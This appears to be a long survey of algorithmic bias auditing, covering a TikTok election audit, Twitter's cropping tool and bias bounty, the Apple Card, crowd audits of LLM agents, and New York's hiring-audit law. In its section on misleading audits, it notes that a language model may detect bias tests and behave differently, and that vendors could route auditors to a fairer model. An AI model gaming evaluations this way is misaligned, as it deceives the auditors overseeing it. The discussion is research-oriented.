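Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their party than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more recommendations from the opposing side. The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, 11.5% and 8.0%. Likes, views, shares, comments and follower numbers did not explain the difference, which came mostly from videos attacking the other party.

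The experiment shows an imbalance in what these accounts saw, but it can't establish that anyone at TikTok intended it. Only 26.2% of the recommended videos had English transcripts, although a check on a sample of the others found a similar political mix. The accounts also watched everything TikTok offered, whereas a person would skip some of it. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) points out that a video starts playing as soon as it loads, which may change later recommendations. To avoid this, its 25 automated accounts requested lists of recommended videos and disconnected before any played. In the election audit, a small initial difference could have grown over six days of watching.

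*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites a study that re-examined earlier TikTok audits and found that their results were hard to reproduce and valid only in the short term. This gives reason to doubt that the election result is a permanent feature of TikTok, but it does not refute what the accounts recorded in 2024. An auditor can reduce some of the noise by copying an account after training, so that both copies start with the same history. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) used this method to compare TikTok's controls for changing what the feed recommends.

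### Blocked accounts and closed data

Ibrahim and colleagues planned to continue until after the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but they had to stop because TikTok stepped up its detection of automated accounts after 11 November 2024.

Platforms' terms of service usually forbid such accounts and often forbid scraping. In 2014 a lawyer advised one of Sandvig's co-authors that scraping almost certainly broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021, but a platform can still close a researcher's accounts. Buying advertisements avoids this problem, but the 2021 study of job ads cost nearly $5,000, and anyone who wants to track changes has to pay again each time.

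Platforms have also reduced official access to their data. Twitter, now X, withdrew free access to its data interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026). In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check new protections for teenagers, such as the default time limits that Meta agreed to in a 2026 US settlement.

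The European Union has gone furthest in requiring platforms to share data with researchers. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers data for studying risks to society, including discrimination and harm to elections. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the European Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the services covered in August 2026. ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the act has no category for AI services.

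*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a conference talk by Katrin Weller, calls this access helpful but imperfect. One obstacle is that neither the act nor its detailed rules define "data". According to a summary of *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), companies interpret the word narrowly, as anonymous totals in a format chosen in advance. Totals by sex or race would be enough to repeat much of the work on advertising, but they would not show which videos TikTok recommended to a particular user after that user watched another.

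## Searches for harms nobody had listed

In the audits described so far, someone suspected that a system treated women or Black patients worse, chose a measure and tested the system. That approach can't find a harm that nobody has thought of. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) mentions a product team that spent many months removing racial and gender bias from image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

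### Reports by users

Shen and colleagues describe "everyday auditing", in which people notice harmful behaviour in a system during ordinary use and try to understand it. They collected 15 cases and found that such an audit can go through four stages: someone notices a problem, tells others, tests explanations with them, and sometimes gets the problem fixed.

Users are better placed than developers to spot a harm when recognizing it takes knowledge that developers lack. A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was addressed to people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. Other users tried more countries and found the same error for some. A few everyday audits grew into formal ones. The *Gender Shades* study of face software, for example, began after a program failed to detect Buolamwini's face.

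Users can investigate a suspected harm more easily if they can talk to each other. Small business owners suspected the review site Yelp of penalising companies that did not advertise with it, and they compared notes on Yelp's own forums. Users who doubted the hotel ratings on Booking.com had few ways to contact one another and mostly acted alone.

Shen and colleagues started from well-known cases and found others by searching news and social media, so their collection consists of complaints that attracted attention. It can't show how many other complaints were mistaken, or were correct but ignored.

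### Twitter's cropping tool

In 2018 Twitter began using a machine-learning system to crop the pictures in people's timelines. The developers had trained it on records of where people look in pictures. The system scored each point in a picture by how likely people were to look there, and cropped the picture around the highest-scoring point.

In September 2020 a researcher named Madland posted a picture of himself with a Black colleague, whose face the video-call software Zoom had failed to recognise. Twitter's cropping tool showed only Madland in the preview. Other users then ran their own tests. Kayser-Bril reports in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that in one of them the tool repeatedly cropped out Barack Obama and kept a white politician. Some users also complained that the tool focused on women's bodies instead of their faces.

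Twitter replied that its testing had not found "evidence of racial or gender bias", as NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020) reported. About a week later, Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) described that testing. Staff had joined two faces from different groups into one picture and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 200 times for each of four comparisons: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female.

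This check may have failed because 200 trials were too few. If the tool chose the white face 54% of the time, a test of that size would have had only about a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. This explanation is likelier than the one Shen and colleagues give, that users did things the team had not anticipated, because the team had anticipated a preference for white faces and tested for it.

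*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) repeated the company's test on photographs of celebrities, using 10,000 random pairs for each combination of race and sex.

| Pair | Group chosen more often | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
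| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

The larger test confirmed the racial complaint, although the gap between women and men was twice as wide as the racial gap. Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of one percentage point, which accounts only for the random choice of pairs. The smallest of their four groups had 213 photographs, each used in about 47 comparisons, so another set of photographs could have given noticeably different results.

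When the researchers scored each photograph separately instead of joining it to another, the tool favoured Black men instead of white men, but it still favoured women. Most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. In 92 trials that one user had run with faces on a plain white background, the tool favoured Black faces. Yee and colleagues consider contrast with the background a plausible cause of the disparity, but they have not proved it and do not think it would excuse the disparity.

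The tool always centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. If one face in a group photograph scored even slightly higher than another, everyone who posted that picture got a crop centred on the higher-scoring face. Yee and colleagues suggest choosing at random among the high-scoring points, or letting the user choose.

Less evidence supported the complaint about women's bodies. Among 100 pictures of women and 100 of men, the crop missed the head in at most three pictures per group, where it centred on things like the number on a sports shirt. However, a sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of missing a fault that affects 2% of women's pictures, which would be a lot of pictures on a large platform.

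Twitter decided to leave cropping to its users rather than try to equalise the rates. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) explains that even a tool with equal rates would stop people from presenting themselves as they wished. In May 2021 the company started showing pictures of standard proportions in full on its phone apps, with a true preview before posting.

### The bias contest

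Twitter had published the tool's code along with its analysis in May 2021. Two months later, it offered prizes for finding further harms. Security teams had long paid outsiders to find software flaws, but this was reportedly the first such contest for algorithmic bias. Anyone with an account at HackerOne, which runs such programmes, could enter Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) between 30 July and 6 August. The team had about four weeks to prepare, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image cropping* (2021).

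The organisers found it hardest to write a scoring system that could compare very different kinds of harm. They awarded points for the type of harm and for the entrant's explanation of why it mattered, as well as for the code. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the winning entries:

- The winner changed details of faces and found that the tool favoured slim, young, feminine and light-skinned ones.
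- The runner-up showed that it rarely chose people with white hair in group pictures, and also studied pictures that included people with disabilities.
- The third entry found that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes.
- Another entry found a preference for emojis with lighter skin.

Twitter's own analysis had covered only race, sex and the focus on women's bodies. Its bug bounty contest added age, weight, disability and language in one week, for $7,000 in prizes, as Tech Brew reported in *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). The Next Web (2021) reported that the winner, Bogdan Kulynych, received $3,500. The $7,000 total is cheap, although it leaves out staff time and the unpaid work of entrants who did not win.

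Kayser-Bril thought the contest mostly showed how powerless regulators were. Twitter chose which system to open and when, and it picked one it was already phasing out. A company has much less reason to invite such scrutiny of a product it depends on.

### The Apple Card

Twitter users could test their suspicion by uploading more pictures, but credit card applicants can't apply to the bank again as someone identical except for sex.

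On 7 November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap between his limit and his own wife's. Customer service could not explain Hansson's case. Hansson told Bloomberg, in remarks quoted by Banking Dive, "It's not a gender-discrimination intent but it is a gender-discrimination outcome." Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, raised both women's limits within days.

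The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated the Apple Card and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It analysed nearly 400,000 applications from New York, using regression to compare women and men with equivalent credit characteristics. The two groups had similar outcomes, and the department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either as disparate treatment or disparate impact. The bank could also explain its decision in every complaint the department passed on. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

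The complainants were right that spouses got different credit limits. But even if a bank treats men and women alike, some couples will have very unequal limits, and the cases where the husband's limit is higher are more likely to spread as evidence of sexism.

The investigation does not fully refute Hansson's point about outcomes. Comparing people with similar credit histories cannot detect a disadvantage that affects women through their credit histories, such as a custom of putting the mortgage in the husband's name. The regulator noted that women in the United States still generally qualify for less credit and pay more for it.

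The complaints did expose another fault. US law requires lenders to explain why they refuse credit, but not why they set a low credit limit, and customers had to wait six months before they could appeal. The bank dropped the waiting period, and Apple's website now explains which data affect a decision.

Most of the people who complained to the regulator had good access to credit elsewhere and were surprised by the result. People whom banks routinely turn down have less reason to be surprised by another refusal and may never report it.

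### Workshops on search rankings

Researchers can also recruit people to look for problems. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, held three workshops at the University of Glasgow with 21 people, many of them students. Each lasted two and a half hours. Participants used a search engine that the researchers had built on a copy of Wikipedia, and completed four tasks:

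1. They searched for "famous doctor" with a ranking method that matches keywords.
2. They repeated the search with a neural model that takes account of meaning.
3. They used an interface with filters, details about each article and a button that balanced the results across groups.
4. They searched for the painkiller "Tylenol" with the neural model, after the researchers had secretly tampered with one article.

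For the query "famous doctor", the neural model got a perfect score on a standard measure of how well a ranking places relevant results near the top. Participants still criticised the results because the doctors were mostly dead, male and European. They also raised problems that the score doesn't cover, such as not knowing where the articles came from and having no way to report a bad result. The researchers grouped these concerns into effects on knowledge, on how groups are represented, on the search infrastructure and on society. The list contains harms that participants perceived or feared, and it doesn't show how often they occur.

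In the last task, the researchers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of a biography of Helen Keaney. This moved it from 17th place into the top five, the only results participants saw. They initially accepted the ranking as genuine and became suspicious only after the organisers repeatedly asked them to look more closely.

Rezk and colleagues think participants trusted the neural model too much because it had done well earlier. That is plausible, but they did not show anyone a manipulated ranking from the keyword method, so participants might have missed the manipulation there too.

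### A crowd-audited atlas of everyday decisions

Most paired tests of language models concern obviously important decisions such as hiring. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for bias in ordinary life instead. They tested agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. To avoid choosing topics by intuition, they took 268 activities from a US government survey of how Americans spend their time and paired each one separately with race, gender identity and political ideology, giving 804 combinations.

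For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable choices, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. It then played 20 invented people from each group and made each person's choice. The researchers measured the gap between the group that made a given choice most often and the group that made it least often. If 18 of 20 women and 8 of 20 men called the nurse, the gap would be 50 percentage points.

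The search found 506 cases of statistically significant gaps, spread across all 17 areas of daily life in the survey. Among the recurring patterns, non-binary characters tended to choose privacy, and very conservative ones preferred paper to digital tools. In nearly half of the cases, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice, which is a much cruder picture of a group than any survey of real people would give.

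The 506 cases do not measure how common bias is. If a scenario showed no significant gap, the model could rewrite it up to three times, and the researchers did not correct for the extra attempts. With four tries at a 5% risk each, chance alone could produce a significant gap in up to 19% of combinations, or about 150 of the 804. The researchers also ran 306 of the cases on two other models, and in more than 92% of those cases the groups' choices followed broadly the same order. This suggests that most of the gaps are not random noise in GPT-5.4's answers. But the other models played the same invented people, so if one group's 20 characters happened to be shyer than another's, all three models would have reproduced the difference.

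To learn which cases people thought deserved attention, the researchers showed pairs of cases to 500 US adults, who made 8,010 choices about which one should have priority for a bias review. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Their combined choices still placed 70 of the 306 cases clearly above or below average, compared with about 17 when the researchers shuffled the answers. People gave priority to cases with high stakes and to cases involving groups whose members all chose alike. The size of the gap mattered only in the cases about politics.

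The participants' written reasons show that some passed over a gap because it matched a stereotype they believed, which is a weakness of this method. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, and another found it realistic. Gender identity cases got the lowest priority overall, including one in which every non-binary character insisted on making their own name tag. A crowd can draw attention to harms that experts would dismiss as trivial, but a low ranking doesn't show that a case is harmless.

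### Searching combinations of traits

A computer can check far more groups than a person can, including combinations that auditors seldom test. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of four groups and a model makes these recommendations:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can reject every Black woman and every white man yet show no gap when audited by sex alone or by race alone. Kearns and colleagues named this problem fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017).

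The obvious remedy is to test every combination of traits, but each added yes-or-no trait doubles the number of combinations. Ten traits give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full combinations. If groups can also be defined by only some of the traits, such as "women over 40" regardless of the other eight, each trait has three settings (yes, no or any), which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possibilities.

Most of these groups are small. If 10,240 people are spread evenly across the 1,024 full combinations, each combination has ten members. Suppose the system's true error rate is 10% in every group. By chance, about 7% of the groups, or 72, will still have three or more errors among their ten members, which is at least three times the true rate. Correcting for many tests, as auditors of hiring records do, removes most of these false alarms but makes a real problem in a group of ten almost impossible to confirm. An auditor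 can instead weight each gap by the size of the group, openly giving up on detecting problems in the smallest groups.

Kearns and colleagues avoid checking every group in turn. Their algorithm is a contest between two programs, a learner that fits the model and an auditor that looks for the worst-treated group:

1. The learner fits the most accurate model it can.
2. The auditor searches for the group whose selection rate differs most from everyone else's. In the example, it might return Black women, whose rate is 0% against 67% for the others.
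3. The learner refits the model with a penalty for that gap.
4. The auditor searches again and may now return white men. The two programs continue until no group's gap exceeds a limit set in advance.

The contest is zero-sum, so the auditor gains whatever the learner loses in penalties. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Kearns and colleagues proved that the contest settles on the best solution within the limit. That solution is a mixture of models, and the system picks one at random for each decision.

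The proof relies on the auditor finding the worst group, which is a learning problem. The auditor tries to predict from people's traits whom the model will select, and any simple rule that predicts this well describes a group with an unusual selection rate. Kearns and colleagues showed that no efficient method is likely to succeed in every case. Ordinary fitting methods often work, but a badly treated group may still exist when they find none.

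In experiments published in 2019, Kearns and colleagues found that common methods for making models fairer often equalised results for each trait separately but left substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of traits. Subgroup search is well suited to finding such gaps, but someone has to choose which traits to search, and it can't find a gap that depends on a trait missing from the data.

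### Error clusters without group labels

Other methods need no list of traits. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines their goal as finding an error slice, a set of similar cases in which a model's average error exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen amount. The search uses data held out from training, because a large model may make almost no errors on its training data.

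*AIA²* (2026) shows one way to do this for text. Like résumé-screening models, the researchers' method starts by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers add the tested model's predictions to this list, and a clustering program then groups texts with similar lists. Combining meaning and predictions lets the groups reflect how the model behaves without mixing unrelated texts.

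Suppose a filter for abusive comments is wrong 5% of the time overall, but 30% of the time in a cluster of 200 comments. A person reads the cluster and sees that most of the comments mention wheelchairs. Finding this problem didn't require anyone to label comments about disability beforehand, but someone still had to judge which comments were abusive and then recognise what the cluster had in common.

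Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce that work in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. Their program picks out the errors it can assign to a slice with the least confidence, a person labels whether each one belongs, and the program learns from those labels. On several slices of a toxic-comment dataset, it was competitively accurate with 2% to 10% of the available labels.

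Researchers usually evaluate these methods on known slices. *CB-SLICE* (2026) took the ten cases most typical of each cluster and counted how many belonged to the known slice that the cluster matched best. If eight did, the method scored 0.8 for that slice. A high score shows that a method can recover known problems, which is encouraging but weaker than evidence that it finds unknown ones.

### Work inside companies

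Developers can look for harms before release, when a mistake is cheapest to fix. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji and colleagues proposed an internal audit in five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors write down what the product is for and whom it could harm.
2. Mapping: they identify everyone involved in building it or affected by it, and interview staff.
3. Collecting documents: they gather records of the data, the model and the design decisions.
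4. Testing: they try to make the system fail, and rank the failures by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's stated principles and recommend whether to release, repair or abandon the product.

The first two stages make a team think about possible victims before it chooses a measure. They still depend on what the team can imagine, and even a hard-working team can miss a harm, as the developers of the captioning software did. Tests can also miss harms if their scope is too narrow. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a finding that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI assess the model alone and only 3% assess the whole system in which people use it.

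Many developers also employ red teams, experts who try to provoke harmful behaviour from a system. When Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, users got it to produce racist and misogynistic messages in less than 24 hours. A red team might have discovered this problem before release. But red teaming does not show how often a failure happens in ordinary use.

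Developers of language models publish some bias results when they release a model. OpenAI's report on o1 (2024) and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 (2025), for example, included scores on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions covering nine kinds of trait, such as age, religion and disability. Many of the questions leave out the information needed to answer them, which tests whether the model falls back on a stereotype. Such a benchmark makes models easy to compare, but it can detect only the stereotypes its makers thought of.

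### What each method costs and misses

| Method | Who has to notice the harm | Main cost | What tends to go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints by users | Someone it affects | Users' unpaid time, then a proper test | Harms visible only across many people |
| Public contest | An outsider with access to the code | $7,000 in prizes at Twitter, plus staff time | Systems that the company keeps closed |
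| Workshops | Recruited participants | £40 per person in Glasgow, plus researchers' time | Faults in results that look convincing |
| Crowd ranking | Paid strangers, after a model finds the cases | $3 per person for the atlas, plus computing | Stereotypes that the crowd believes |
| Subgroup search | A program | Data on people's traits | Traits not in the data, and very small groups |
| Error clusters | A program, then a person who interprets the cluster | Correct answers for many cases | Errors that are scattered, or that the labels share |
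| Internal audit | Staff | Staff time before release | Uses and cultures unfamiliar to the team |

Twitter's case needed three of these methods. Users raised the suspicion, staff ran enough trials to measure it, and contestants found biases that neither group had considered. Users also raised the suspicion about the Apple Card, but only a regulator with the power to demand records could test it properly.

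The people who do this work do not always benefit from it. Cha points out that even audits led by users mostly produce advice for developers, which may come too late to help the person who reported the harm. Twitter said it offered prizes partly because people had done such work for free in the past.

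## Results of audits required by law

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have an independent auditor test certain kinds of software for bias before using it to screen applicants for jobs in the city, and to publish the results. No government had previously required bias audits of commercial products, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law.

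### What Local Law 144 requires

The text of the law, New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, gives employers three main duties:

1. Have an independent auditor test the tool no more than a year before using it.
2. Post a summary of the results on the company's website.
3. Tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that the tool will assess them and which characteristics it will consider.

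The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

Most employers rent these tools from vendors, but the law places no duties on vendors. Employers also decide in practice whether the law applies to them. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrowed this to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weights more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives equal weight to the software's score, a recruiter's rating and a writing test therefore needs no audit, but would need one if it gave the software's score half the total weight.

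If a tool selects or rejects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. These are some of the rows in the city's own worked example:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.83 |
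| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

If a tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. The impact ratio compares these shares. But few employers interview half of their applicants. If two groups of 1,000 people each have 500 members above the median, the ratio is 1.00. If the employer then interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 150 of them come from the first group, the second group's impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

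### What the calculation leaves out

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. In the city's second example, a tool that scores "culture fit" rates 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women above the median, a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that ratio and keep using the tool without breaking the law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

Auditors don't have to check whether the tool picks good workers or disadvantages older or disabled applicants. They also don't have to report whether a gap is statistically significant. The only ratio below 0.8 in the table is based on 17 people, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

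To deal with small groups, the rule lets auditors omit the impact ratio of any category that supplies less than 2% of the data. This would remove the ratio of 0.79. But a percentage is a poor test of whether a sample is too small. In a vendor's file of a million applicants, an auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 19,000 people. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

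### What employers posted

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices in October and November 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites. The 391 employers were mainly companies that had hired Cornell graduates, plus leading internship providers and some employers already known to have posted audits.

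| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

It is tempting to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law, but the study explains why nobody can know. An employer with no audit on its website may:

- use no such tool;
- be unaware of the law;
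- have decided that its tool falls outside the law;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit and be withholding it;
- have posted its audit where the students did not find it.

Another innocent explanation for a missing notice is that employers may send notices by email or post. The study calls this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm compliance but not noncompliance. Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

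Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted were below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail this rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

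An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason to withhold it. The city's fine for one continuing violation cannot exceed $547,500 a year, but a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Withholding results can make failures look much rarer than they are. If 40 of 100 audited tools fail the four-fifths rule and 35 of those 40 employers withhold the result, the public sees 65 audits, of which only 5 (8%) show a failure.

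### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had already checked. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had found one problem, while the reviewers found at least 17 possible violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results.

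All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. The review therefore shows that the department missed faults in documents it examined, but provides little evidence about employers that had published nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Even a perfect helpline would have been of limited use, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them or whether the employer gave the software's score enough weight for the law to apply.

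Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, had told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). After the review, the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to check audits more carefully and consult the city's technology office, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all the possible violations the reviewers had found. The department said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it had hardly looked for any.

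### Enforcement in 2026

The department became much more active after Sam Levine took over as commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists its early actions under him, including a lawsuit against a delivery platform over unpaid wages and a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency. None of the actions on that April list was brought under Local Law 144.

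By November the department had a larger budget and a new research and analytics division, and its priorities included algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The department now has more capacity to enforce the audit law, but it still has to find out which employers use the tools.

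### How an accurate audit can mislead

An audit with a narrow scope can mislead readers even if every number in it is correct. For example, a company might audit the tool that ranks applicants but not the recruiter's filter that removes people with gaps in their employment. Readers may assume the result covers the whole hiring process.

New York's rule also lets an employer rely on data a vendor has pooled from many employers, as long as the employer contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Pooling can hide disparities in particular jobs, as it did in the pymetrics data. It can also make an employer's own behaviour very hard to detect. If an employer supplies 500 of 100,000 records, switching from rejecting everyone to accepting everyone would change the overall selection rate by only half a percentage point.

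Companies can also select which true records to release. Suppose a lender has approved 60% of men and 40% of women. If it publishes 500 files from each group, half of them approvals, every file is genuine but the disparity disappears. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2020) shows that a company can choose such a sample so that it still closely resembles the full data in other respects. An auditor who compares the two may therefore notice nothing, so the safest defence is for the auditor to draw the sample.

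A system may also behave well only during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A vendor could likewise route an auditor's queries to a fairer model, and a language model may detect an obvious bias test even if nobody designed it to.

Researchers have looked for questions that make this kind of deception harder. In *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), Yan and Zhang propose that an auditor choose applicants whose scores reveal enough about the model that every model of the declared type matching those scores has nearly the same gap between groups. The auditor keeps the scores, and any model the company deploys later must match them.

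Checking a model against its recorded answers works for simple models, but a very flexible one can match all of those answers and treat everyone else differently. *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (2024) proves that, for models able to fit any data, no method of choosing the audit questions does better than random sampling. A company that recognises the sampled questions can still answer them falsely.

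*Robust ML Auditing Using Prior Knowledge* (2025) suggests testing systems on cases whose correct answers only the auditor knows. A company that alters its answers to equalise results between groups will usually get some of those cases wrong, so an unexpected loss of accuracy is a warning sign. The method requires reliable answers, which auditors have for face recognition but seldom for hiring. In hiring, a more practical check is to compare the answers given to the auditor with the scores that real applicants received. Auditors need the employer's logs to do this, and New York's law does not guarantee them access.

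### What independence requires

New York's rule excludes auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. It also bars auditors from working for the employer or vendor, or having a financial interest in either, but only during the audit, so an auditor could hope for a consulting contract afterwards. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad results may lose next year's work to a more lenient competitor.

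The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits, which *Null Compliance* cites as a parallel. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers made several changes:

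- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, and measuring pollution is easier than deciding how to audit a hiring tool. But New York could adopt the first three changes without agreeing on a better fairness measure. Pymetrics paid Northeastern University in full before seeing the findings, which removed one pressure on its auditors, but the company had still chosen them.

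### From a disparity to liability

An audit that finds an impact ratio below 0.8 provides evidence for only the first of the three steps in a Title VII disparate-impact case.

At the second step, employers usually try to prove that a practice is job-related by using a validation study, which checks whether people who score well on a test also do well at work. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected one such study because the company had relied on supervisors' vague rankings of its workers. The company had also tested mainly experienced white employees in senior jobs, although it used the tests to choose newcomers for junior ones. A company that trains a model on its current best performers may face a similar objection, because these people can differ from applicants in age, experience and race.

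If the employer succeeds, the applicant has to point to a less discriminatory alternative. For a written test, that might be a different test, while a computer can produce thousands of possible alternatives to a machine-learning system.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Many models can be about equally accurate and still recommend different people. Suppose an employer's model has an impact ratio of 0.72, and 70% of the people it recommends go on to meet their sales targets. A data scientist could search for an alternative as follows:

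1. Fit 500 models with different inputs, settings and weights.
2. Discard those whose recommended applicants would meet the targets less than 70% of the time.
3. Among the rest, pick the model with the highest impact ratio.
4. Test that model again on applicants who played no part in the search.

The last step guards against choosing a model that measured well only by chance. If 200 models all have a true impact ratio of 0.78, and each measurement is typically off by 0.03, with independent errors, the highest measured ratio will be about 0.86. That model's advantage will mostly disappear when it scores new applicants.

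Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show formally that if a court judges models only on past data, someone who already knows the outcomes can nearly always construct an alternative that looks better but that nobody could have found in advance. They conclude that a numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm is not enough and that courts must also ask what search was reasonable. They also prove that finding the best alternative can be computationally hard, but the limits they find are too weak to excuse a company from searching.

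Searches can also show that no less discriminatory alternative exists, at least among simple models. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method for linear models, which add up weighted inputs. The method either returns a model that reduces the disparity without performing worse or certifies that no linear model built from the same inputs can do so. In tests on real consumer finance data, some ordinary models discriminated more than necessary. Such a certificate would help an honest lender as much as an applicant, but it would not rule out a less discriminatory model that is more complex or uses better inputs.

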